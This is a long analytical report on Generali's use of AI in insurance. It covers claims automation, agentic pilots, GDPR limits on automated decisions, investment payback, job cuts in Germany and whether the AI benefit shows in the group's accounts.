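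The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, covered AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk in its August 2025 *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*. The opinion creates no new duties but explains to supervisors how existing insurance law, such as the duty to treat customers fairly, applies to these systems. Insurers should first judge how much harm a system could do, considering, for example, how many customers it affects, how independently it acts and whether the law requires people to buy the cover. They should then match their controls to that risk, including bias checks, record-keeping, human oversight and explanations that customers can understand.

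Under this approach, a motor pricing model needs stricter controls than an assistant that helps underwriters navigate a platform. An insurer also remains responsible for AI it buys from a supplier, so GC&C would have to answer for mistakes made with Sixfold's software.

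## How does AI cut the cost of claims?

AI can make claims cheaper by reducing the work of handling them or the amount the insurer pays out. Payouts are much larger than handling costs, so a small reduction in payouts can save more than a big gain in efficiency. Generali's main long-run figure for claims, a 40% productivity gain, appears to concern only handling.

### One damaged car, from first report to recovery

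In a hypothetical example, a driver stops at a junction and another car runs into the back of hers. Her policy covers damage to her own car, apart from a €300 excess that she pays herself. She claims from her own insurer instead of waiting for the other driver's.

The insurer uses an agentic system, in which a coordinating program chooses the next task, calls other software to do it, and hands the claim to a person when it reaches a limit the insurer has set. The program is usually built on a language model. Generali has not described its own system in this much detail, so the steps below show how such a system can work.

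A driver describes an accident in an app and uploads photographs. The system extracts the time and place, opens a file and prompts her to add a missing picture of the other car's number plate. If she mentions that her neck hurts, a person takes over, because an injury claim needs medical evidence and often a negotiation.

The system then checks that the policy was in force and covers this kind of damage. Most of that is a database lookup and needs no AI. A language model can help with unusual clauses, such as one that excludes delivery work. If the driver's description suggests that she was delivering parcels, the system should refer the question to a person, because she could be left with no payout.

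The garage sends an estimate of €3,000. An image model identifies the damaged parts in the photographs, and the system compares them with the estimate:

| Item on the estimate | € | What the photographs show | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bumper and tailgate | 2,300 | Clear damage | The system accepts it |
| Repainting a rear door | 300 | No damage | The system queries it and the garage withdraws it |
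| Radar sensor behind the bumper | 400 | Nothing, because the bumper hides it | A human assessor asks for a picture with the bumper off, sees a crack and approves it |

Software can check for fraud at the same time, looking for photographs reused from older claims, signs of editing, or earlier accidents involving the same two drivers. The consultancy BCG warned in 2023 that fraudsters can also use generative AI to add convincing detail to false claims.

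A fraud flag is weak evidence by itself. Suppose that 2,000 of an insurer's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about three out of four flagged claims are honest. An investigator needs to look at the file before the insurer refuses a claim.

The driver's claim raises no flag. The agreed repair costs €2,700, and after the excess the insurer owes €2,400. That is below this insurer's €3,000 limit for payments without human approval, so the system pays the garage. It would stop the payment if the bank details differed from the garage's usual account.

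The last step is to recover the money from the other driver's insurer, since that driver was at fault. The system sends the insurer a demand for €2,400 with the photographs attached, and follows up. A person takes over if the other side disputes fault. Busy claims departments can easily neglect this step, because the customer already has her car back and nobody complains if the money isn't pursued.

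The share of claims that can be processed without human involvement depends on the type of claim. In German pet insurance, it was 49.7% in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, which describes the work as reading invoices and checking them against the policy. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an agentic system that handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Car repairs usually cost more and involve more judgement than pet or food spoilage claims.

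### Less work or smaller payouts

Suppose an insurer settles 100,000 claims a year. It pays out €210 million and recovers €10 million from other insurers, for a net €200 million. Handling costs another €10 million, or €100 per claim. AI might then bring these savings:

| Invented claims book | Saving, € million a year |
| --- | --- |
| Handlers do 40% less work per claim | 4.0 |
| The insurer removes an average overcharge of €200 from a tenth of claims | 2.0 |
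| It detects 400 more false claims, worth €2,500 each | 1.0 |
| Recoveries rise from €10 million to €12 million | 2.0 |

The last three rows add up to €5 million, which is only 2.5% of net payouts but more than the insurer gains by cutting handling work by 40%. A lower repair bill also saves money immediately, whereas the insurer has to turn saved handling time into lower wages or extra business, as in underwriting.

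If the insurer handles claims faster but misses more inflated estimates, and its payouts rise by 2%, the extra €4 million cancels the entire handling saving. Careful checking takes time, so saving on handling can conflict with saving on payouts. AI helps most where it makes checking cheap, for example by comparing every estimate, rather than just a sample, with the photographs.

The same arithmetic applies to Generali on a larger scale. Its property and casualty claims for 2025, excluding natural catastrophes and before discounting, came to 64.3% of revenue, or about €22.7 billion. One percent of that is €227 million, which is more than the €200 million benefit Generali expects from AI by the end of 2026. Saving even a fraction of a percent on claims would provide a substantial part of that benefit.

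It is unclear whether the €200 million includes lower payouts. AWS listed Generali's older saving under operating costs and separately mentioned better "technical results", such as more accurate decisions on eligibility and claim amounts. That suggests the older figure excluded payouts, but the November figure could include both operating savings and lower payouts. Generali's efficiency target wouldn't capture payout savings because it is based on the GEX ratio, which counts only expenses. Terzariol told analysts in May 2026 that the ratio reflects the group's work on claims, IT, customer operations and underwriting, according to Generali's transcript.

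### The tools Generali has described

AWS reports that since Generali began settling some claims automatically, settlement time has fallen from several days to one day, and to seconds for simple health claims. The model that proposes payouts in injury negotiations could affect the amounts paid as well as the work needed to settle claims.

A second kind of tool assists handlers but leaves the decision to them. Generali's *KAssis* (2025) describes an assistant that the group built with its Swiss business, where handlers manage dozens of cases a day and have to keep track of documents, guidelines and deadlines. KAssis finds information, extracts key data, points out inconsistencies and suggests ways to settle. In early 2025 the project team tried it on 50 claims of varying complexity and reported "measurable gains in productivity", but did not give the measurements. By October 2025 the team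 was preparing it for everyday use in Switzerland, and Generali hoped to use it as a model for other countries.

A test on 50 claims may be enough to show that a tool saves time, but it is too small to show that the tool is safe. If KAssis made a serious mistake in 2% of claims, a test of 50 would have a 36% chance of finding none (0.98^50). Over 100,000 claims, the same error rate would produce 2,000 serious mistakes. Handlers might catch many of them, which is a good reason to begin with a tool that assists them.

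The agentic systems are the most ambitious of the three. Sesana told analysts in March 2026 that Generali was starting with "material damage", meaning damage to property rather than injuries. It was running a couple of pilots in Eastern Europe and a couple in Spain and Portugal. He said the pilots were going well but gave no results.

Generali does not appear to be late in adopting agentic AI. In EIOPA's survey of generative AI, only 84 of 957 applications were agentic, and most of those were at an early stage, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Forty-nine of the 84 dealt directly with customers, for example as chatbots, and the other 35 were for back-office work.

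### What does the 40% measure?

The 40% figure comes from slide 19 of Generali's presentation of its 2025 results. On the March call, Farquhar Murray, an analyst at Autonomous Research, described it as the "long-run potential" for claims management, "namely the 40% productivity gain". Neither Murray nor Sesana defined it in Generali's transcript, and it could mean two different things:

| For a handler who now settles 10 claims a day | Claims per day | Work per claim, compared with now |
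| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% more claims per handler | 14 | 71% |
| 40% less work per claim | 16.7 | 60% |

If a handler settles 14 claims in the time that 10 used to take, each claim takes 10/14 of the old time, or about 29% less. If each claim instead needs 40% less work, the handler can settle 10/0.6, or nearly 17, in that time, a productivity gain of 67%. Productivity normally means output per hour, so the first reading is more likely. But companies also use the word loosely to mean time saved, and it isn't clear from the exchange on the call which meaning was intended.

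In the invented claims book, the likelier reading lowers the handling saving from €4 million to €2.9 million. If handling costs Generali 5% of its €22.7 billion of claims, as it does of net payouts in the invented book, the company spends about €1.1 billion a year on it. A 29% reduction would save roughly €320 million and a 40% reduction roughly €450 million. The 5% is an assumption, because Generali doesn't publish its handling costs separately. Both savings are upper limits, because they ignore the cost of the software and apply the gain to every kind of claim, while the slide may refer only to the property damage claims that the pilots cover.

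Even so, the calculation helps explain why Sesana expected most of the benefit to come after the current plan. A gain of that size in claims alone would be comparable to the €350 million Generali hopes to get from all its uses of AI in 2027.

Sesana's answer on timing was also less specific than the slide. Sesana gave a horizon of three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031, for "significant efficiency", but didn't repeat the 40% figure. The 40% is therefore an estimate of what may be possible, with no firm date.

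Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's and Morningstar's reports on the November Investor Day mention neither the 40% nor the pilots. Some claims tools are presumably saving money already, since Rosanes credited claims with part of the increase in the AI benefit. The savings more likely come from the older automatic settlements than from the agentic systems, which were still on trial eight months earlier.

### Is there really no bottleneck?

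Murray also asked what might hold the work back and how hard it would be to extend it to other businesses. Sesana replied that "there is no bottleneck" and called the expansion "a natural development of the technology", but also described several things that would take time.

The system has to be adapted to each country. Some parts should transfer easily, because a dented bumper looks the same in Lisbon and Budapest, but policy wording, repair prices and the rules for recovering costs differ. In Italy, for example, a driver who was not at fault usually claims from their own insurer, and the insurers then settle with each other largely on the basis of flat-rate amounts. An agent that had learned to demand the exact repair cost from the other insurer would need a different final step there.

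Different computer systems add to the work, and Generali's shared insurance platform, "Insurance in a Box", should help. Generali (2026) announced that the platform was live in Spain and Switzerland in February 2026 and due to follow in Portugal, Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia. On the same day, the software company RGI (2026) announced that Generali had chosen its product to centralise life, property and casualty and claims systems, initially covering about 15 million policies. RGI listed the same six countries, so its product is apparently the software behind the platform.

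The list includes Spain and Portugal, where two of the pilots are, and an agent built on the shared platform should be easier to reuse in the other countries that adopt it. But the list doesn't include Italy, Germany or France, Generali's largest markets. A success in Portugal would be weak evidence of how quickly the group could connect an agent to the older systems in those countries.

Allianz found that its claims assistant worked well for motor and property claims but had trouble with scanned documents in health claims, and it had to adjust the tool for each type. If Generali has the same experience, it will have to repeat some of the development for each type of claim as well as for each country.

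Staff also need time to adapt. Sesana said employees would have to learn a new tool and get used to "variability in the outcome". Two human handlers may already value the same dent differently, but Sesana expected the variation from AI to be different. A language model can give two different answers to the same file on the same day, and a small change in a customer's wording can alter the result. Handlers have some sense of which colleagues are strict or generous, but they would have to learn where the software is unreliable.

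Andrea Pietrasanta, Generali's head of data, AI and automation, told AWS nearly the opposite, that automating a service makes it more "consistent and less prone to error". Both claims can be right about different software. A fixed rule that pays every invoice below €200 from an approved clinic will always give the same answer, while an agent that interprets free text may not. As Generali moves from rules to agents, it will have to test for consistency, for example by running the same claims several times and comparing the decisions.

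Sesana may have meant only that no unsolved technical problem prevents this, which is plausible. Even if all the pilots succeed, the group-wide saving could still arrive years later, because each country has to adapt the system and train its staff. For a 2027 target, a slow rollout matters as much as a technical obstacle would.

### Wrong refusals and underpayment

In the example of the damaged car, no photograph showed the €400 sensor behind the bumper. If the system had removed it from the estimate, the insurer would have recorded a saving, but the driver would have had to pay for the sensor herself or drive without it.

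Mistakes of this kind can make an AI programme look more successful than it is. Suppose the system in the invented claims book wrongly refuses 500 valid claims worth €2,000 each and underpays another 5,000 by €100 each. Payouts fall by €1.5 million. If nobody notices, the insurer counts that amount in its accounts as part of the benefit, although it owed the money to its customers. Complaints, court cases and lost customers may cost the insurer money later, but those costs are hard to trace to the software.

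Insurers also have more reason to look for overpayments than underpayments. Overpayments cost them money, so they pay staff to find them. Customers who are underpaid may not know what the policy entitles them to, or may decide that €100 is not worth an argument. A model trained on past settlements can learn the same bias, because the records of customers who accepted too little look like successful settlements.

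Human handlers make these mistakes too, and software could reduce them. The same comparison that finds an overcharge can find an item the garage forgot, or a benefit the customer didn't know to claim. Whether AI makes settlements fairer depends partly on whether the insurer uses it to look for underpayments as well as overpayments.

An insurer can measure how often its system wrongly refuses or reduces claims by giving a random sample of those claims to experienced handlers, without telling them what the system decided, and counting how often they disagree with it. It can also publish how many customers appeal and how many of them win. It can pay customers any money it finds it wrongly withheld and subtract that amount from the reported AI benefit. Generali's statements about the pilots and KAssis include no error rates, and the coverage of the €200 million has no information on how the group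 treats wrong decisions.

Giorgio Ripamonti, who scouts for investments at Generali, led a workshop on AI risks and liability at a London conference in March 2026. According to Generali (2026), he urged people there not to think only about efficiency, but also about who is accountable when AI is used, how the risks may change and how transparent the models will be.

### What GDPR Article 22 requires

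The EU AI Act's high-risk entry for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims. The main specific limit on automated claims decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a claim almost certainly has such an effect, because it determines what the insurer will pay under a contract. The article protects individuals, so it doesn't apply to claims by companies.

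The GDPR allows such decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An insurer that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let customers explain their side, contest the decision and have a person step in. It must also tell customers that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. Allianz's privacy notices, for example, explain when it may handle a case fully automatically.

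The driver in the example has a contract with her insurer, so the insurer could rely on the first exception. Lawyers can still argue about whether an automated decision is "necessary", because people could settle the claim too, as they did for decades. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the text so that the possibility of a human decision would not rule out the exception.

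Automation is harder to justify legally when the insurer of the driver who caused the accident deals directly with the woman whose car he hit, because it has no contract with her. It needs either her explicit consent or a national law that allows automation. Germany's law lets insurers fully automate a decision that grants what the person asked for. An insurer there can let software alone approve the full amount, but under that rule it can't let software alone refuse the claim or cut €400 from it.

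The law protects health data more strictly. If the woman also claims for a neck injury, the insurer can't base a fully automated decision on her medical records unless she explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The same condition applies to the simple health claims that Generali settles in seconds.

An insurer can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. The same argument could apply to a fraud score that claims handlers almost always follow.

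This limits how much work AI can remove from contested claims. A handler who settles 10 claims in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, and one who settles 14 has about 34. That may be enough time if software does the typing and searching. But if the insurer saves the time by discouraging handlers from disagreeing with the software, the human review may no longer satisfy the law.

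## What does the programme cost in money and jobs?

Generali plans to invest €1.2–1.3 billion in technology and AI over the three years of the 2027 plan. Teleborsa reported that it had invested €0.9 billion of that by November 2026. An even pace would have brought the total to about €0.8 billion. To stay within the range, Generali would have to reduce its investment from about €40 million a month to €22–30 million.

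Generali has not disclosed how much of this is for AI. In August 2026 Marco Sesana told reporters that a good part of the money, but not all of it, would go to AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. He also said that the range dated from the original plan, so Generali raised its AI target in March 2026 without raising the budget.

Some of the €0.9 billion has probably not reduced profit yet. A company that builds software it will use for years can often record the spending as an asset and spread the cost over those years. For example, a hypothetical €10 million system with a five-year life would lower profit by €2 million a year.

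### How long would it take to earn the money back?

A simple payback period is the cost of an investment divided by the yearly gain. The table uses €1.25 billion, the middle of Generali's range, with the two AI figures from 2026.

| AI's share of the €1.25 billion | Payback at €200 million a year | Payback at €350 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 75% | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
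| 50% | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The payback period for AI alone should be shorter than the top row suggests, because that row counts the whole budget as the cost of AI. Much of the money pays for general technology, and the AI figures presumably leave out its other benefits, such as lower maintenance costs. The missing figure for AI's share of the budget matters a great deal, because few companies would turn down software that pays for itself in under two years, but software that takes six years may already need replacing by then.

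Even the top row is not a strict upper limit, because it leaves out Generali's AI spending before 2025 and possibly running costs. If the tools cost €50 million a year to run and Generali has not subtracted that from the €200 million, the gain is €150 million and the payback on the whole budget is 8.3 years.

### Why one AI tool needs shared systems

Generali needs some of the general technology to benefit from AI across the group. Every insurer has a core system, the software that records its policies, calculates premiums and pays claims. A multinational insurer often has a different core system in each country because it bought local companies that already had their own.

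An AI tool for water damage claims has to find the customer's policy, check its limits and record a payment. One country's system might record a burst pipe as code 17, another might use the same code for burst pipes and floods, and a third might only have a claims handler's notes. A language model may be able to interpret all three, but programmers still have to connect it to each system and test that it pays the right amount to the right person.

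If 40 companies each had their own core system and used the same 16 AI tools, the group would need 640 connections between systems and tools. With one shared system it would need 16, plus 40 projects to move the companies onto it. The real numbers would be lower, since not every company needs every tool, but the group would also have to retest the connections whenever it changed a tool.

Generali's *Excellence in Group Operating Model* makes a similar case for centralising. It describes expanding shared services so that the whole group can benefit from automation and AI. Generali aims to improve the insurance business's cost-income ratio (its costs as a share of its income) by three percentage points over the plan.

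There are also good arguments against a shared system. Moving old policies is slow and risky, especially life policies that have decades to run on terms nobody sells any more. A fault in a shared system can also stop work in several countries at once. AI somewhat weakens the case for a shared system, because language models can now write much of the software that connects old systems, which makes the connections cheaper to build. People still have to check that each connection pays claims correctly.

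### Insurance in a Box and Generali Core Tech

Generali is extending its shared core system, Insurance in a Box, from Spain and Switzerland to four more countries. In February 2026 the group set up a software unit, Generali Core Tech, to manage and develop the platform.

Generali says Core Tech will have around 150 experts, who will use generative AI to help write software and will work with IT teams in each country. The project's first phase includes about 15 million policies, probably less than a fifth of the group's total, since Generali has 75 million customers and many are likely to hold more than one policy.

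The unit probably takes up little of the budget. Assuming each expert costs €100,000 a year, the unit costs €15 million a year, and each year's cost is just over 1% of the three-year total. Most of the money must go elsewhere, perhaps to software licences, cloud computing, moving policies and local IT projects.

Core Tech could contribute to the AI benefit by writing software more cheaply and by giving claims and underwriting tools a common system to run on. David Cis, the group's chief operating officer, said AI was "radically changing software development processes", but Generali has not published a measured saving from this. The common system will take longer to produce a benefit, because Generali began by building its claims agents for individual countries.

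### What has the MIT partnership delivered?

The investment programme also includes research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In March 2026, Philippe Donnet told analysts that three applications were close to delivery and that new lines of research were on schedule for that year, according to Generali's transcript. Eight months later, the investor statement quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor listed MIT as a strategic partner but did not mention a finished application.

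The three applications may well be in use by now, but Generali has not said publicly what they do, what they save or what the partnership costs. There is no good reason yet to credit MIT with any particular part of the €200 million.

### Training, and what happens to the time saved

Teleborsa reported that Generali's "upskilling index" reached 61% at the end of September 2026 and that the group's training increasingly focuses on AI. It did not define the index. If the index is the share of employees who have completed a training programme, about 54,000 of Generali's 88,000 employees have done so, though completing a course is weak evidence that someone's work has changed.

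Management presents AI as a way to improve jobs. Generali's *AI/Gen AI Adoption* describes employees spending less time on routine tasks and having more energy for "higher value-added work", with people overseeing the algorithms' output. This is plausible for a claims handler who spends half the day copying information between screens.

Investors, though, want the saved time to raise profit. Growth could serve both aims, since a company whose staff become 10% more productive can keep them all if it has 10% more work. But Generali's growth comes mostly from higher prices. According to Generali's transcript, Giulio Terzariol said in August 2026 that volume accounted for a little less than 20% of growth in motor insurance and almost a third in other property and casualty business.

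If premiums grow by 6% a year, those shares imply only about 1–2% more business to handle each year. At that rate, Generali would need roughly five to eight years to absorb a 10% productivity gain through growth. It would have to turn any gain that growth didn't absorb into better service, new kinds of work or fewer employees.

### Early retirement and restructuring charges

Generali has already been paying employees to leave. In 2025 it booked restructuring charges in Italy, Germany, Spain and Portugal, and an analyst at the Italian bank Mediobanca recalled many early-retirement plans in the fourth quarter. The charges in Spain and Portugal relate to integrating Liberty Seguros, an insurer Generali had bought.

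Cristiano Borean told analysts in March 2026 that these measures together should add slightly more than €100 million a year to profit before tax from 2028. He expected the fastest payback in Germany, followed by Spain and then Italy. In March he also spoke of further charges of about €100 million a year for 2026 and 2027, and in August he cited guidance of €100–150 million for 2026.

These restructuring charges fall outside the operating result, so the AI benefit can appear to cost less than it does. Suppose Generali spends €200 million on restructuring over the two years and half of it makes AI savings possible. Adding that €100 million to the full technology budget would lengthen the payback period from 3.6 to 3.9 years, assuming a benefit of €350 million a year. The difference is small, but for a single office the charge could exceed the cost of the software.

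### Do these savings overlap with the AI target?

Borean mentioned AI and the restructuring benefit separately when he explained how earnings could grow after the plan. This suggests Generali treats them as two sources of profit, but some money could still be counted in both figures.

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool takes over the work of 50 claims handlers, and 50 handlers then retire early, which cuts the wage bill by €3 million a year. The AI team attributes the €3 million to the tool, and the finance team attributes it to the early retirements. Profit rises by €3 million, not €6 million, because both teams are counting the same saving.

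Generali's AI ambition and the restructuring benefit add up to about €450 million a year if they don't overlap, but only €350 million if AI accounts for all the restructuring savings. The total is probably somewhere in between. The Liberty savings are the least likely to overlap, because a merged company can close duplicate offices and retire duplicate systems without AI. Savings from early retirement in claims or administration are more likely to overlap, because early retirement is one of the main ways to turn saved time into lower costs.

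The restructuring benefit probably overlaps less with the €200 million expected by the end of 2026, because it does not reach its full size until 2028. Some overlap is still possible, since a run-rate figure can include savings from people who left only recently.

### 800 jobs in Germany

AI spending and job cuts appear together most clearly in Germany. On 23 October 2026 Generali announced that it would cut a further 800 jobs there by the end of 2030, about 9% of its German workforce of 9,100. *Generali streicht 800 Stellen in Deutschland* (2026), a news report in the Austrian magazine *trend*, lists Aachen, Nuremberg and Stuttgart as the sites that will close. Generali will create five regional centres and keep three other offices.

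Stefan Lehmann, who runs the German business, said the plan was a response to rapid and drastic changes in the insurance industry and would allow the company to keep growing profitably. The company expects most of the reduction to come from voluntary departures, retirement and normal turnover. It also plans to hire people with skills it considers important for the future.

Two reports link the plan with AI, though neither shows that AI caused the job cuts. Economía Digital's *Generali recorta 800 empleos en plena apuesta por la IA* (2026) reported that the German business would also invest hundreds of millions of euros in AI and digitalisation. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, citing Reuters, reported that AI would add about €100 million a year to the German operating result from 2027. It also reported that the German business aims to cut its cost-income ratio from 57% in 2024 to 52% by 2027, a five-point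 cut compared with the three points planned for the group's insurance business.

Given the timing, the €100 million cannot come mainly from these 800 jobs, at least at first. If each job costs €80,000 a year, again an assumption, the full cut will save €64 million a year. If people leave at an even pace from 2027 to 2030, only 200 will have gone by the end of 2027, saving €16 million a year. Most of the AI benefit would have to come from earlier job cuts, lower claims payments, fewer outside contractors or extra sales.

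The German figure is also large for the size of the workforce, at about €11,000 per employee. If the group total is €350 million, the rest of Generali would gain only about €3,200 per employee. Germany may have more business per employee, partly because an outside sales company, DVAG, sells many of its policies. Or the group may now expect more than €350 million, which would fit the report of a raised target in November. The two figures may also measure different things.

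It is unclear how many of the 800 jobs will go because of AI. Closing three offices saves rent and management costs with or without new software. In August, after a question about early retirement, Borean also said that pension reform in Germany was an opportunity to "streamline further". Attributing all 800 job losses to AI would overstate its effect, but AI may make it easier for Generali to manage without replacing people who leave.

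### What employees' representatives have agreed

For many German employees, the immediate problem is the office closures. By one estimate, about 1,500 people work at Generali's Aachen office, nearly twice the number of jobs the company is cutting across Germany. *Generali schließt Standort in Aachen*, a report by Belgium's German-language broadcaster BRF, says the office will merge with the one in Cologne. The cities are about 70 kilometres apart, so employees who keep their jobs may face a long commute or have to move.

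A month after the announcement, management reached an agreement with the group works council, which represents employees across the German companies. Dobler (2026), in *Generali und Konzernbetriebsrat einigen sich auf den Abbau von 800 Stellen*, reported that the 800 cuts would go ahead by 2030 and that employees would have a guarantee until 2032, presumably against compulsory redundancy. Under German law, a works council can negotiate compensation for employees who lose out from such a plan but generally can't veto the plan, so its agreement doesn't show that employees welcome the cuts.

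Italian unions have likewise accepted fewer jobs as long as people leave by choice. First Cisl (2023), a union for finance workers, said the essential tools for dealing with any surplus staff were voluntary, paid early retirement and bringing outsourced work back into the company. On 15 December 2025 the unions and Generali renewed their agreement on job protection, which also covers retraining and moves to other roles. Fisac Cgil, another finance union, called the renewal a result of great value ahead of the next business plan in its statement *Gruppo Generali*.

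Generali and its European Works Council, which represents employees in several countries, have signed a joint declaration on technology and AI. Generali describes it as a set of shared principles for a "human-centric approach". Such principles may give employees a say in how the company introduces a tool, but they offer less security than a guarantee with a fixed date.

The Italian protection runs until 31 December 2027, but Sesana expects much of the gain from AI in claims to come later. Generali's next plan is due around the turn of that year, so the unions may have to negotiate the next renewal before they know how much the company expects AI to save.

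## Can the AI benefit be seen in Generali's accounts?

Generali's accounts have no separate line for AI. Any benefit would appear within wages, software costs, claims payments and premiums, which also change for other reasons. An outsider can still check whether the benefit is large enough to notice and whether the figures it should improve have improved.

### €200 million next to €8 billion

The €200 million that Generali expects is 2.5% of its 2025 operating result of €8,004 million, and the €350 million it hopes for in 2027 is 4.4%. Profit often changes by more than these amounts for other reasons. The operating result grew by €709 million in 2025, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was about €505 million higher than a year earlier.

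The accounts so far also contain less than the full €200 million, because that figure is a run rate. If the benefit grew evenly from zero at the start of 2025 to €200 million a year at the end of 2026, the 2025 accounts would contain €50 million of it, about 7% of that year's profit growth. The first nine months of 2026 would contain about €75 million more than the same months of 2025, or 15% of the profit growth between those two periods. That would be a useful contribution, but nobody could identify it in the group's profit without more information.

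### Has the GEX ratio fallen?

Savings on work should show up in the GEX ratio, Generali's general expenses divided by its gross insurance revenue. The ratio covers only property and casualty insurance, so it misses any savings in life insurance or asset management.

| Period | GEX ratio | Compared with | Change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13.9% | 14.4% in 2024 | −0.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 13.7% | 14.3% in the first quarter of 2025 | −0.6 |
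| 2027 (implied by the target) | 12.9% | 14.4% in 2024 | −1.5 |

The 13.7% is better compared with the first quarter of 2025 than with the 13.9% for the whole of 2025, because one quarter can differ from a full year for seasonal reasons. The 0.2-point difference from the full-year figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed. The improvements of 0.5 and 0.6 points largely overlap, since most of the time between the two first quarters was in 2025. Adding them to get 1.1 points would count much of the same progress twice.

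Generali needs another full point over 2026 and 2027, so keeping up the 2025 pace would be just enough. Management gave no newer GEX figure when it discussed the half-year results in August, according to Generali's transcript.

The ratio can also fall without anyone working faster. If the price of a policy rises from €100 to €107 while the cost of running it stays at €14.30, the ratio falls from 14.3% to 13.4%. Much of Generali's recent growth has come from higher prices. Deputy chief executive Giulio Terzariol said on a call transcribed by Generali that property and casualty revenue grew by €575 million, or almost 7%, in the first quarter of 2026, but volume grew by only about 1% in motor and 1.8% in other lines.

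Those figures imply revenue of about €9.0 billion for the quarter. They also imply that general expenses rose by about 2%, from €1.21 billion a year earlier to about €1.24 billion. The ratio fell because revenue rose faster than expenses.

Efficiency may still have improved, since wages rise too. If wages and other prices rose by 3% (an assumption) and the volume of business by 1.5%, costs would have been about €1.26 billion without any efficiency gain. Actual costs were some €26 million lower, or about €100 million over a full year. Rounding in the two ratios alone could put the true annual figure anywhere between roughly €70 million and €140 million. The estimate also covers every kind of efficiency gain, including ordinary automation and the merging of offices after an acquisition.

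### What the ratio leaves out

The GEX ratio covers only some of the cost of handling claims. On the May 2026 call, William Hawkins, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, put the claims-handling costs in the ratio at only about €800 million. As he understood it, the ratio includes general costs, such as a claims department's offices, but excludes costs tied to a particular claim, such as an outside assessor's fee for inspecting a car. He asked why Generali used such a narrow measure when the excluded costs were at least as easy to cut.

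Terzariol replied that insurers normally divide the costs this way in their accounts. He added that claims handling accounted for 0.2 points of the 0.6-point improvement in the first quarter. On quarterly revenue of €9.0 billion, that is about €18 million. This is the closest thing in the accounts to a measured saving in claims work, though he did not say how much of it came from AI.

Hawkins's objection matters particularly for AI. If software that reads photographs replaces an outside assessor or finds an overcharge on a repair bill, the saving lowers the loss ratio but leaves the GEX ratio unchanged. The GEX ratio could therefore understate the benefit of AI in claims, even while higher prices make the ratio look better.

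### Selling costs rose by more than administration fell

When Generali presented its 2025 results in March 2026, David Barma, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out that selling costs had pushed up the full expense ratio. By his reckoning, it was almost one point above its level at the start of the plan. He asked how Generali would get back to a flat expense ratio by 2027.

| Change from a year earlier, points of revenue | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
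| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling costs | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Administration | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Full expense ratio | +0.6 | +0.4 |

In 2025 the fall in administration was worth about €106 million and the rise in selling costs about €317 million, three times as much.

Terzariol answered that Generali had set targets for the GEX ratio, which was improving as planned, and for costs as a share of income, but never for the full expense ratio. He said selling costs were higher because Generali was selling more of the kinds of insurance that cost more to sell, and because it was paying agents larger incentives, some of which depend on how profitable their business is. But he conceded that "we are not 100% happy", according to Generali's transcript, and said the group would now try to stabilise selling costs as well.

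In May he added that much of the increase came from Europ Assistance, the group's travel and assistance business. Without it, the first-quarter expense ratio was roughly flat at 28.7%, and selling costs rose by about 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

The reply is reasonable where AI is concerned. A tool that speeds up claims has no direct effect on an agent's commission, so the GEX ratio is the better place to look for AI's benefit. But commissions reduce shareholders' profit as much as wages do, and in 2025 Generali's selling costs rose by more than it saved on administration.

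Agents' bonuses also make the AI benefit harder to see in the accounts. If AI improves the choice of risks, the business becomes more profitable and some agents earn larger bonuses, so part of the benefit would appear as a higher cost.

### Why the combined ratio can't isolate AI

The combined ratio includes both claims and expenses, so in principle it should capture AI's full effect on property and casualty insurance. If the whole €200 million came from that business, the ratio would fall by just under 0.6 points.

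Generali's property and casualty combined ratio rose by 0.5 points in the first nine months of 2026, to 92.8%, from the 92.3% reported in Generali's *Financial Information as of September 30th 2025* (2025). Without discounting, it rose by 0.9 points, to 95.1%. Natural catastrophes cost €1.47 billion and large man-made losses €323 million, according to 金融界's *忠利集团前三季度经营利润同比增8.5%达64亿欧元，财险综合成本率升至92.8%* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Catastrophes cost €593 million in the whole of 2025. Chief financial officer Cristiano Borean said no other nine-month period in the group's history had brought such heavy losses from these events, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

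With a swing of that size, neither a rise in the combined ratio nor the 1.4-point improvement in 2025, when catastrophe losses halved, is evidence of whether AI has worked.

Subtracting catastrophe losses isn't enough to isolate any AI benefit, because Generali deliberately offsets some of their effect. When old claims cost less than expected, it can release some of the money it had set aside for them. In May 2026 Borean described a "dynamic interplay" between these releases and catastrophe losses. The group releases more after heavy catastrophes and less in a quiet year, within the limits of its best estimate of what it owes. This makes profit more predictable, but it also makes a small, steady improvement harder for an outsider to find.

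The most promising place to look for a benefit from AI is the cost of this year's ordinary claims, excluding catastrophes and claims from earlier years. This cost fell by more than one percentage point of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and by close to 1.5 points excluding man-made losses. That is worth about €135 million in the quarter, or €540 million a year at that pace. Generali attributes far less than that to all its uses of AI, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

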